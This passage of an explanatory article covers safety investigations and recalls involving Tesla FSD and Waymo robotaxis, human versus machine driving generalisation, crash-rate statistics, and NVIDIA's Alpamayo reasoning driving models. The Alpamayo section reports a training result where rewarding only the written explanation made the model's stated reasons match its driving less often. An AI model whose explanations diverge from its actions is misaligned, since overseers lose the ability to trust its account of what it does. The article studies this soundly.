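3. What did the sensors and software register? A car that never detected a red light has a different fault from one that detected it and drove on.
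4. How common was the situation? If the car meets it every day, a shortage of training examples is an unlikely cause.
5. What did any human do? A supervising driver may have pressed the accelerator, or had no time to brake. A driverless car may have followed advice from a remote operator.

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, requested most of this information from Tesla in a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline had to show how the system classified the traffic signals, whether that classification conflicted with the map, what path the system planned, what warnings it gave and how the driver used the steering, brake and accelerator. NHTSA also requested the software and map versions for every incident. It asked how the system works in general, but did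 not ask directly whether a network or a written rule had made each decision. Tesla may request confidential treatment for business information, so some of its answers may never become public.

Whether a crash counts as involving Full Self-Driving (FSD) can depend on the definition. According to the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active in the last five seconds before it. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD swerves, the driver takes over and the car crashes eight seconds later, only NHTSA's definition would include the crash.

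### Tesla and traffic law

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged on 7 October 2025. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December NHTSA had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under its standing order and 4 media reports. It said these "may relate to the alleged defect", so 80 is not a count of confirmed violations.

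Eighteen complaints and one media report describe cars that did not stay stopped at a red light, did not stop fully, or did not detect and display the signal correctly. In six crash reports, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. Other reports describe cars crossing double yellow lines, turning into oncoming lanes or going straight on from turn-only lanes.

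City drivers encounter red lights all the time, so a lack of examples is a poor explanation for these failures. Because red lights are so common, even a very low failure rate would produce repeated failures. If FSD handled a million red lights a day and ran one in ten million (both invented figures), it would run about 37 a year. The reports are not enough to calculate the true rate, because many failures go unreported and the opening document does not include the number of miles driven with FSD on.

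Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's transportation authority and police, NHTSA concluded that the problem may be repeatable. Something about the junction probably contributed, perhaps the position of the signals or an error in the map. An unusual junction may be rare in the training data even though red lights are common, so rarity could still explain these failures.

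NHTSA understands that Tesla has taken action at the Joppa junction, but does not say what Tesla did. If Tesla corrected a map, part of the cause lay outside the network. If Tesla retrained the network on recordings from Joppa, the cause was more likely in the network itself, and similar junctions elsewhere would need testing too.

A car may also stop at a red light and then set off for other reasons. Ordinary recordings contain many cars turning right on red after stopping, which is usually legal in the United States, and the network may have learned the behaviour from them. It may also respond to cars in the next lane whose light has turned green. These are guesses, but Tesla could test them by replaying the recorded scene in simulation with the neighbouring cars removed, or with only the signal changed.

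One owner's complaint suggests a perception failure instead, but doesn't establish one. Carrier Management (2025) quotes a Houston driver who told NHTSA in 2024 that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals", and that the car ran red lights and stopped at green ones. A driver can see only what the screen displays, and Elluswamy has said that such readable outputs are auxiliary in Tesla's network. The screen may therefore show a red light correctly while the planned path ignores it.

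The biggest gap in the public record is which software version was running in each incident. Musk's statement that no line of code told the car to stop at stop signs was about version 12, while an earlier version had the rolling-stop function written into its code. The file covers every version that Tesla has labelled FSD (Beta) or FSD (Supervised), but the opening document does not match incidents to versions, so it does not show how many involved an end-to-end network.

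It is also unclear what the drivers could have done. NHTSA is examining whether some manoeuvres happen too suddenly for a driver to supervise them. Some cars reportedly moved into an oncoming lane with little warning. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or recall from this investigation. The reports are good evidence that cars using FSD sometimes break basic traffic laws, but it is hard to tell from them why.

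### Tesla in poor visibility

NHTSA opened a separate investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. By then, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

FSD includes a degradation detection system, meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's answers to its questions, NHTSA found further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

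These crashes are weak evidence against end-to-end learning in particular. Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021, and FSD now relies only on cameras. A modular system with the same cameras might also miss the vehicle ahead.

Poor visibility also requires a decision about speed. A careful driver goes slowly enough to stop within the distance she can see. With a visible distance s, a delay t before braking and the braking formula from earlier, the highest safe speed v satisfies:

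v·t + v²/(2μg) = s

With a one-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car that can see 40 metres ahead can stop within that distance if it is travelling at about 63 km/h or less. NHTSA's summary gives no speeds for the nine crashes, so it does not show whether the cars had slowed enough for what their cameras could see.

Rarity does not obviously explain this case either, since NHTSA calls the conditions "common". The software version is again uncertain, because NHTSA does not state it. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, three months after Musk demonstrated version 12. NHTSA also does not say whether the degradation detection system is a trained network or a set of written thresholds.

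Tesla began developing an update to that system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had received it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA suspects that some crashes are missing from the count. NHTSA (2026) will assess whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond.

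### A school-zone petition and a closed freeway

In October 2026 NHTSA also opened file DP26010 on a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that 1,000 vehicles are involved. These vehicles run Tesla's automated driving system, so the petition does not cover supervised FSD in private cars. NHTSA counts four reports and no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence is three videos.

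A school-zone limit often applies only at certain times, so the car has to connect the sign with the clock or a flashing light. A video of a car speeding in a school zone cannot show whether it misread the sign, used an outdated map or copied drivers who speed there. NHTSA has opened a file on the petition, but this does not mean it has accepted the allegation. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026), the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

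After a serious crash, investigators may not know whether the driving system was on. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver told investigators he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was on, and the police had not released the software version. If the driver's account is true, investigators also need to find out why the car's driver monitoring did not respond to him.

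### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's taxis are only partly end-to-end, but they have also failed in ways that would look like evidence against end-to-end learning in a purely end-to-end car.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left side, passing the extended stop arm and students who were getting off nearby.

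Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces this kind of failure to a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car on.

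Avoiding obstruction is a sensible goal, but here it took precedence over the legal duty to wait. The feature for priority vehicles already existed, and the failure appeared when Waymo changed the prediction method. Waymo does not state whether the feature consists of written rules, so the case cannot be used as evidence against written rules. It does show that a design with distinguishable functions can fail because of how those functions interact.

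Engineers identified the behaviour in October and Waymo finished deploying a fix on 17 November, but cars continued to pass school buses. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and said at least five happened after Waymo's update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

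One of the later incidents involved a human error. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. The software had flagged a possible school bus, but Waymo had designed the system so that a wrong answer could send the car past the stop arms.

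School buses stop every school day, so these failures are not good examples of the long tail. Waymo's other failures include several that are.

### A power cut, floodwater and closed lanes

In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo taxis stalled at them. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), the cars blocked streets and held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars. These figures need confirmation from a better source, because HeadTopics is a news aggregator and its account of the January school-bus incident differs from the NTSB's.

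Drivers in California must treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, which is an easy rule to write down. The HeadTopics account does not explain whether the cars lacked that rule, could not apply it in the traffic or were waiting for remote help. It does suggest that dozens of taxis waiting at dead lights at once can block a city's streets, a problem that a test with one car would miss.

The flood case is easier to interpret, because Waymo reported what the car had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. The car had detected the water but responded badly, so better detection alone would not have fixed the problem. As an interim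 remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads at higher risk of flooding. This protects the cars but does not teach the software to judge water depth.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. According to Waymo, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo did not specify which cause applied to which car.

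By 29 June, all the affected cars had new software that recognised construction zones better and ranked hazards differently. But in November, California banned Waymo from its freeways after more cars entered closed construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the state called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Another Waymo tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the freeway to hold back traffic. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this manoeuvre confused him when he first saw it, but he slowed down and stayed behind. Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country and issued another recall, for which it was still developing a remedy.

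A second recall that month concerned police officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction and had a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source that cites Waymo's filing, adds that the car had stopped as instructed and moved forward after passing traffic hid the officer. If so, the car needed to keep following the instruction while the officer was hidden, much as it has to keep track of a cyclist who passes behind a van.

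A self-driving car can also hit a hidden pedestrian even when its software has no gap in its knowledge. In Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo reported that she had minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026), and HeadTopics gives the car's speed as about 17 mph. With a one-second delay and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from that speed and about 6 metres from 10 mph. To judge whether the Waymo should have avoided her, an investigator needs to know how far away she was when she became visible, and whether the car should already have been going slower because of the children and parked cars nearby.

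Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. These recalls can't be used to test that claim, because they describe failures without giving the miles driven between them.

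## Comparing the model's generalisation with a human driver's

Most people expect a new driver to avoid a mattress in the road, though few drivers have practised it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sets out LeCun's well-known argument about human and machine learning. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then the company's chief AI scientist, argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the best automated systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and still drive less reliably. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful, But AI Still Can't Learn* (Gairola, 2026) reports that he repeated the claim in February 2026.

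### What the 20 hours leave out

Estimates of the hours needed to learn to drive are rough for both humans and machines, and they depend on what "learning to drive" includes. Britain's driving agency says the average learner takes about 45 hours of lessons and 22 of private practice. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that a new driver can start reasoning through the job after six hours of education. For machines, LeCun's *Learning From Observation* gives hundreds of thousands of hours for imitation learning. DAVE-2 learned to follow lanes from about 72 hours, but it couldn't have driven across a town.

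The teenager also has years of other experience. By the age of 17, someone who is awake for 14 hours a day has spent about 87,000 hours seeing and moving, including some time crossing roads on foot. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brains and AI, calls comparing her practice hours with Waymo's training data "apples-and-oranges" for this reason. The 447,000 hours in Waymo's scaling study are about 22,000 times the 20 hours of practice LeCun cites, but only about five times her waking hours.

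That second ratio isn't a fair comparison either. Most of her waking hours had nothing to do with traffic, and Waymo's models received a ready-made description of the scene, so they didn't have to learn perception. LeCun himself attributes human efficiency to the model of the world that people start building in infancy. His figure of 20 hours is therefore better evidence that people can reuse experience from outside the car than that they need little experience.

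### What people know before they drive

In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that infants expect objects to move as connected wholes, follow continuous paths and affect each other only on contact. Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. In *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) showed babies a screen that swung backwards and hid a box. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped against it. Some psychologists attribute the longer looking to simpler preferences for new or familiar displays.

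If the usual interpretation is right, a learner driver has expected hidden objects to continue existing since long before her first lesson. When a cyclist passes behind a van, she expects the cyclist to reappear. A driving network has to get that expectation from its design or its training recordings.

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) studied adults in *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding*. They showed people towers of blocks and asked whether each would fall. They then wrote a program that made the same judgement in three steps:

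1. It estimated where each block was, with some random error.
2. It simulated what gravity would do to the tower and repeated this with different errors.
3. It used the share of simulations in which the tower fell as its answer.

The program's answers matched people's judgements well, including some of their mistakes about towers that were stable but looked precarious. If the brain runs similar simulations, that would explain how a driver can predict what a mattress will do without having seen one on a road, though the match doesn't prove that it does.

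People's intuitive physics also has gaps. When McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, many drew a curve, although the ball goes straight. Walking also doesn't teach people that braking distance quadruples when speed doubles.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) argues that machines need starting knowledge of physics and of other minds similar to people's, and the ability to build causal explanations from reusable parts. In one of its examples, a network called DQN practised the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours and still scored far below a person who had practised for two hours.

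Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) replied that machines should acquire most of this knowledge by learning, with as little built in by hand as possible. Lake and colleagues insist only that the knowledge be in place early, whether it is innate or learned. Later work narrowed the gap in practice time. In 2021 EfficientZero, which learns its own model of each game, beat the human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. The gap in Frostbite was therefore due at least partly to the learning methods of the time, and is weak evidence of a permanent limit on neural networks.

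It is not yet known whether driving networks can get the same benefit from general training. SimLingo had such training, but its performance still showed a large drop on Fail2Drive's new scenes.

### Novice drivers and hazard perception

Crash records show that new drivers are far from competent, although Olson told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old fresh from driving school has a "superpower" because she can reason her way through situations she has never seen. In Nova Scotia, Canada, Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) found that new drivers' crashes fell from about 120 per 10,000 drivers in the first month with a licence to about 70 in the seventh, a drop of about 41%. Foss and colleagues (2011) found that teenagers in North Carolina crashed about 50% more often in their first month of driving alone than after a year.

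These drivers had all passed a test, so the hours people practise before the test understate how long it takes to learn to drive safely. Inexperience probably isn't the only cause, since new drivers may also change where and when they drive. Still, McKnight and McKnight (2003) studied young drivers' crash reports and attributed most of the crashes to routine failures, such as not looking properly or not adjusting speed, rather than to deliberate risk-taking.

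Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2005) measured where drivers looked in a simulator. Some scenes had a hidden danger, such as a lorry parked in front of a pedestrian crossing. Novices aged 16 and 17 looked towards the danger in about a third of cases, compared with about half for drivers in their twenties and two-thirds for drivers aged 60 to 75. A novice may be able to work out that a child could step out from behind the lorry but still not think to look there.

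### Strange objects and late reactions

Adults rarely have trouble recognising that an unfamiliar object is in the way, but reacting in time is harder. Paul Olson and Michael Sivak (1986) put a piece of yellow foam rubber in the road just beyond the crest of a hill and measured how long unsuspecting drivers took to brake. About 95% reacted within 1.6 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 32 metres in that time. Green (2000) reviewed such studies and put the typical braking reaction at about 0.7 seconds when the driver expects to brake and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises her.

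Drivers can also choose the wrong response. Adams (1994) concluded from earlier experiments that drivers facing an obstacle tend to brake even when steering would work better. On real roads, some steer when they should not. Tefft (2016), writing for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, estimated that road debris contributed to more than 200,000 police-reported crashes in the United States from 2011 to 2014, which caused more than 500 deaths. Nearly 37% of those deaths followed a swerve to avoid an object.

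Nobody counted how many drivers got past debris safely in those years, so these figures don't give a failure rate. They do show that recognising debris is not enough to prevent a death. The learned models in Fail2Drive often failed earlier, because they did not treat an unfamiliar object as an obstacle.

### Waymo's crash rates

Developers usually compare their cars with human drivers by counting crashes per mile. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes from the same places and types of road.

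The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Waymo's rate was 96% lower for crashes with a reported injury, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 87% to 99%. It was 91% lower for crashes in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Waymo's overall rates of injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes were also significantly lower.

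*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study available as a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by people. Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crash involvements per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

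Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure reflects about three such crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on how researchers define a crash. Waymo has to report minor contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues' sample included 372 reports from driverless Waymo cars, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate directly with the human rate would make Waymo look 83% worse.

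Teoh and colleagues instead read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" for 25 crashes and "maybe" for 39, and counted both. Had they counted only the "yes" crashes, the reduction would have been about 88% instead of 68%. Their judgements are subjective, but they chose the count less favourable to Waymo.

Location and road type matter just as much. Both studies left out freeways, where Waymo did not carry passengers without a driver at the time. That makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't cover freeway driving. In San Francisco, Waymo's current human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without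 either adjustment. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below theirs.

Other features of the comparison also affect the result:

- Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any better driving.
- The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. It shows how people drive on average, which is worse than an attentive person can drive.
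- The average human-driven car is older and has fewer safety features. This seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.
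- Rare outcomes need far more miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate they would have expected only about 1.1, and there would have been a 33% chance of seeing none.

Waymo is also the only company in the study by Teoh and colleagues that published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. For other companies, researchers can compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but they can't work out from it how often the cars crash.

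Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars crash less than average human drivers on the streets it serves, but the cars also rely on written rules and maps, so it is poor evidence about purely end-to-end models. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". To measure the network's contribution, outsiders would need to know how often the other parts of the system override it and what would have happened otherwise.

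A crash rate is also a poor measure of how a driver handles rare situations. At the average speed in Waymo's scaling study, 271.3 million miles take about 22 million hours. If a car comes across a mattress on the road once in a million hours, Waymo's fleet would have come across about 22 in that distance. The cars could have hit every one without much effect on the overall injury rate.

### Tesla's safety claims

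Tesla's FSD is closer to a pure end-to-end design, so a reliable crash rate for it would be more relevant. In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human-driven one. In November, Musk claimed 85% fewer crashes in a chart he showed shareholders.

Reuters examined the method behind these claims and asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review it. Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but compared them with federal data on all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many towed cars have no inflated airbags. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation using airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold.

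Benedetti cautioned that even this did not make FSD three times safer. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, while American vehicles overall average 12.8 years and often lack features such as automatic emergency braking. The original figure also included Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways. Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025 but still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes, and now claims that FSD is seven times safer. If that mismatch still inflates the result threefold, FSD would be a little over twice as safe, before accounting for vehicle age or road type.

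Road type alone can create such an advantage. Suppose that people and FSD both crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles on city streets (invented figures). If highways make up 80% of FSD's miles, its overall rate is 1.6 crashes per million miles. If they make up 40% of human drivers' miles, the human rate is 2.8. FSD then appears 43% safer, although its crash rate is the same as people's on each type of road. Tesla's own data shows that drivers mostly use FSD on highways, and research on driver assistance finds that people often switch it off when traffic gets complicated.

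Supervision adds another bias. If FSD would cause 100 crashes without supervision and the supervising drivers prevent 95 of them, the statistics include only five. Tesla's five-second rule for attributing crashes to FSD can lower the count further.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated these criticisms in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026. Much of the letter relies on Reuters, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The senators add that Tesla collects crash data over the car's own connection, so it may receive no data when a severe crash destroys the equipment. Senator Markey's office (2026) also points out that NHTSA does not require companies to report the miles they drive. The senators asked the agency to collect mileage, road type and operating conditions, and to require companies to disclose the data behind their safety claims.

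Tesla's robotaxis do not depend on a driver behind the wheel, but their record is short. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, reports that the cars in Austin do four times worse than human drivers by the company's own figures. Reuters put that fleet at only about 50 cars, some with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Comparing every minor robotaxi contact with only the crashes that human drivers report would be biased against Tesla, just as the raw Waymo count is biased against Waymo.

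None of these statistics shows whether FSD is safer than a human driver. Tesla could provide much better evidence by publishing crashes and miles driven for each road type and software version, along with the occasions when drivers took over.

### A fair experiment

A direct comparison of generalisation would test people and models on the same unfamiliar scenes in the same simulated car. Fail2Drive's paired routes would be a good start, because each unfamiliar scene has a familiar version. Researchers would measure how much each driver's performance drops from the familiar version to the unfamiliar one.

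Recognition is whether the driver detects the object and identifies it as relevant. The researchers can pause the simulation for some participants and ask what is ahead. For a model, they can read its detections or probe its internal values, although neither proves that the plan uses the information. Choice is whether the driver takes an action on a list of acceptable ones, which experts agree on before anyone drives. Timing is the delay between the object becoming visible and the driver first braking or steering.

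One collision score is not enough to compare a model with a human driver. For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a mattress becomes visible 60 metres ahead, with traffic in the other lane. At a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car needs 29 metres to stop, so the driver has about 1.5 seconds to react. A person who brakes fully after 1.6 seconds hits the mattress at about 14 km/h. A model that could react in 0.3 seconds but does not treat the mattress as an obstacle hits it at the car's full speed of 72 km/h. Both collide, but only the person recognised the object and correctly chose to brake.

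The hazards would have to surprise the human participants. A person who has just met one blocked road will expect another, so each participant should meet only one or two hazards in a long, ordinary drive. A model with fixed weights and no memory between runs can drive every scene. The researchers should include both novices and experienced drivers, and check that the model's training data contains nothing like the test scenes.

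The comparison would still be somewhat unfair. A model trained in the simulator is better adapted to its graphics than the participants are, while one trained on real images may be less well adapted. People also tend to pay more attention when they know someone is watching, so the experiment would measure how well they can drive rather than how they usually drive.

A Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) comes close to this design. It reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with either Waymo's software or a mathematical model of a sober human who always watches the danger. When the replaced driver was responding to someone else's mistake, the human model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%. The study tested both in the same scenes, and the human model is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

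However, the study had no human drivers, and Waymo built both the software and the human model. The crashes also involved ordinary road users rather than unfamiliar objects. The human model represents how quickly an attentive person reacts to a conflict, so it cannot show whether a person would recognise an object such as a mattress sooner than a network does, or choose a better response after recognising it.

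## Adding reasoning in words

Some developers start with a vision-language model already trained on text and images from the internet, then train it to write out its reasons before it plans a path. They want to give cars second-hand knowledge, like that of a person who has never driven through floodwater but has read that it can be deeper than it looks.

### What the internet could teach a car

The internet contains traffic codes, warnings about floods and descriptions of police hand signals. A network trained on such text may have learned some physics and law that driving recordings rarely show. General training seems to help with road scenes. On LingoQA, a set of questions about driving videos, the general-purpose model GPT-4V scored 59.6% without special training for the test, according to *Alpamayo-R1*. Cosmos-Reason, the model inside Alpamayo-R1, scored 66.2% after extra training on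 physical scenes.

Writing the reasons down could make this knowledge more useful. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes that the water ahead may be too deep, it becomes more likely to write "stop", and a path planner that takes those words as input can plan a stop. This might have helped the Waymo car that detected floodwater but only slowed down.

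Knowledge from the internet is still implicit, even though developers can ask the model about it. The right answer may also depend on the country, as with Japan's white and yellow lines. A text that describes ice as slippery does not specify how much more distance a car needs to stop. SimLingo had general training too, but its explanations mentioned vehicles that were not there.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

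NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on a collection of 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, using two forward-facing cameras. For 700,000 short clips, it also had written explanations, which it calls a "Chain of Causation". Explanations in older datasets were often vague, such as advice to be cautious, or referred to events that had not yet happened. NVIDIA therefore gave its human labellers a fixed procedure:

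1. Find the moment when the driver made a decision, usually about half a second before the car reacted.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment and list whatever could affect the decision.
3. Watch the next six seconds, discard the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list.
4. Write an explanation that links the decision to the items noted in step 2.

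To produce enough examples, NVIDIA had models such as GPT-5 write labels. It also used GPT-5 to grade the labels, and these grades agreed with human judgements 92% of the time. But the driver's thoughts aren't recorded, so a label written by a person or a model may give the wrong reason for what she did.

The language model first learned to write paths as coded tokens, then to write explanations as well. The action expert, the separate network that produces the path on the road, learned from recorded sequences of acceleration and curvature. A program mixes such a sequence, a, with random noise, ε:

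aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded sequence. The action expert learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recording. On the road it starts from noise and takes five or ten small steps in the direction it predicts.

The action expert's training loss measures only how well it predicts a − ε and has no term for agreement with the explanation. If the images are enough to predict the driver's path, the network can reach a low loss while making little use of the words.

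### Rewarding agreement

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations and bring them into line with the paths. For each scene, the model generates several answers. A program compares each answer's reward r with the group's average r̄:

A = r − r̄

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. The reward has three parts. Another language model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference label. A rule-based program gives one point if the stated speed and steering actions both match the path, and none otherwise. The third part penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the recorded path.

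*Alpamayo-R1* reports what happened as NVIDIA added each part to a small version of the model with 0.5 billion weights:

| Rewards used | Average path error | Explanation grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Explanation and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

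Rewarding only the explanation improved the explanations, but they matched the driving less often. A developer who judged the model by its text alone would have thought it had improved. Rewarding agreement between the explanation and the driving corrected this. However, NVIDIA describes the coded path tokens as the part that suits reinforcement learning, while the action expert produces the path on the road, so agreement learned on the tokens may not fully carry over to that path.

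### What NVIDIA's tests show

The best evidence in NVIDIA's paper that reasoning helps comes from comparing models of the same size trained on the same driving data. On difficult scenes, the model trained only on paths had an error of 0.994 metres over about six seconds, counting only the best of six predicted paths. Training it to name simple actions first, such as "gentle decelerate", lowered the error to 0.928 metres. Training it on full causal explanations lowered it to 0.868 metres, nearly 13% below the path-only model. About half the gain came from naming the action alone. On ordinary scenes, full explanations reduced the error by only 4.8%.

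The closed-loop evidence is weaker. NVIDIA used 75 difficult simulated scenes in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. The share of scenes where the car left the road fell from 17% (±3 percentage points) to 11% (±2). Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction, but one percent of 75 scenes is less than one scene. The average distance between failures rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but only from 0.86 to 0.87 when NVIDIA left out close encounters that were not the car's fault. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there, so some of the worst errors may be missing.

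### From Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 2 Super

NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists three models in the Alpamayo family: 1 Nano, 1.5 Nano and 2 Super. The first two have about 10 billion weights each, according to the trade magazine Pipeline. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has about 34 billion. NVIDIA says it trained the model on about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million explanations, more than five times as many explanations as in the Alpamayo-R1 paper. The model can use up to seven cameras, which cover the car's whole surroundings.

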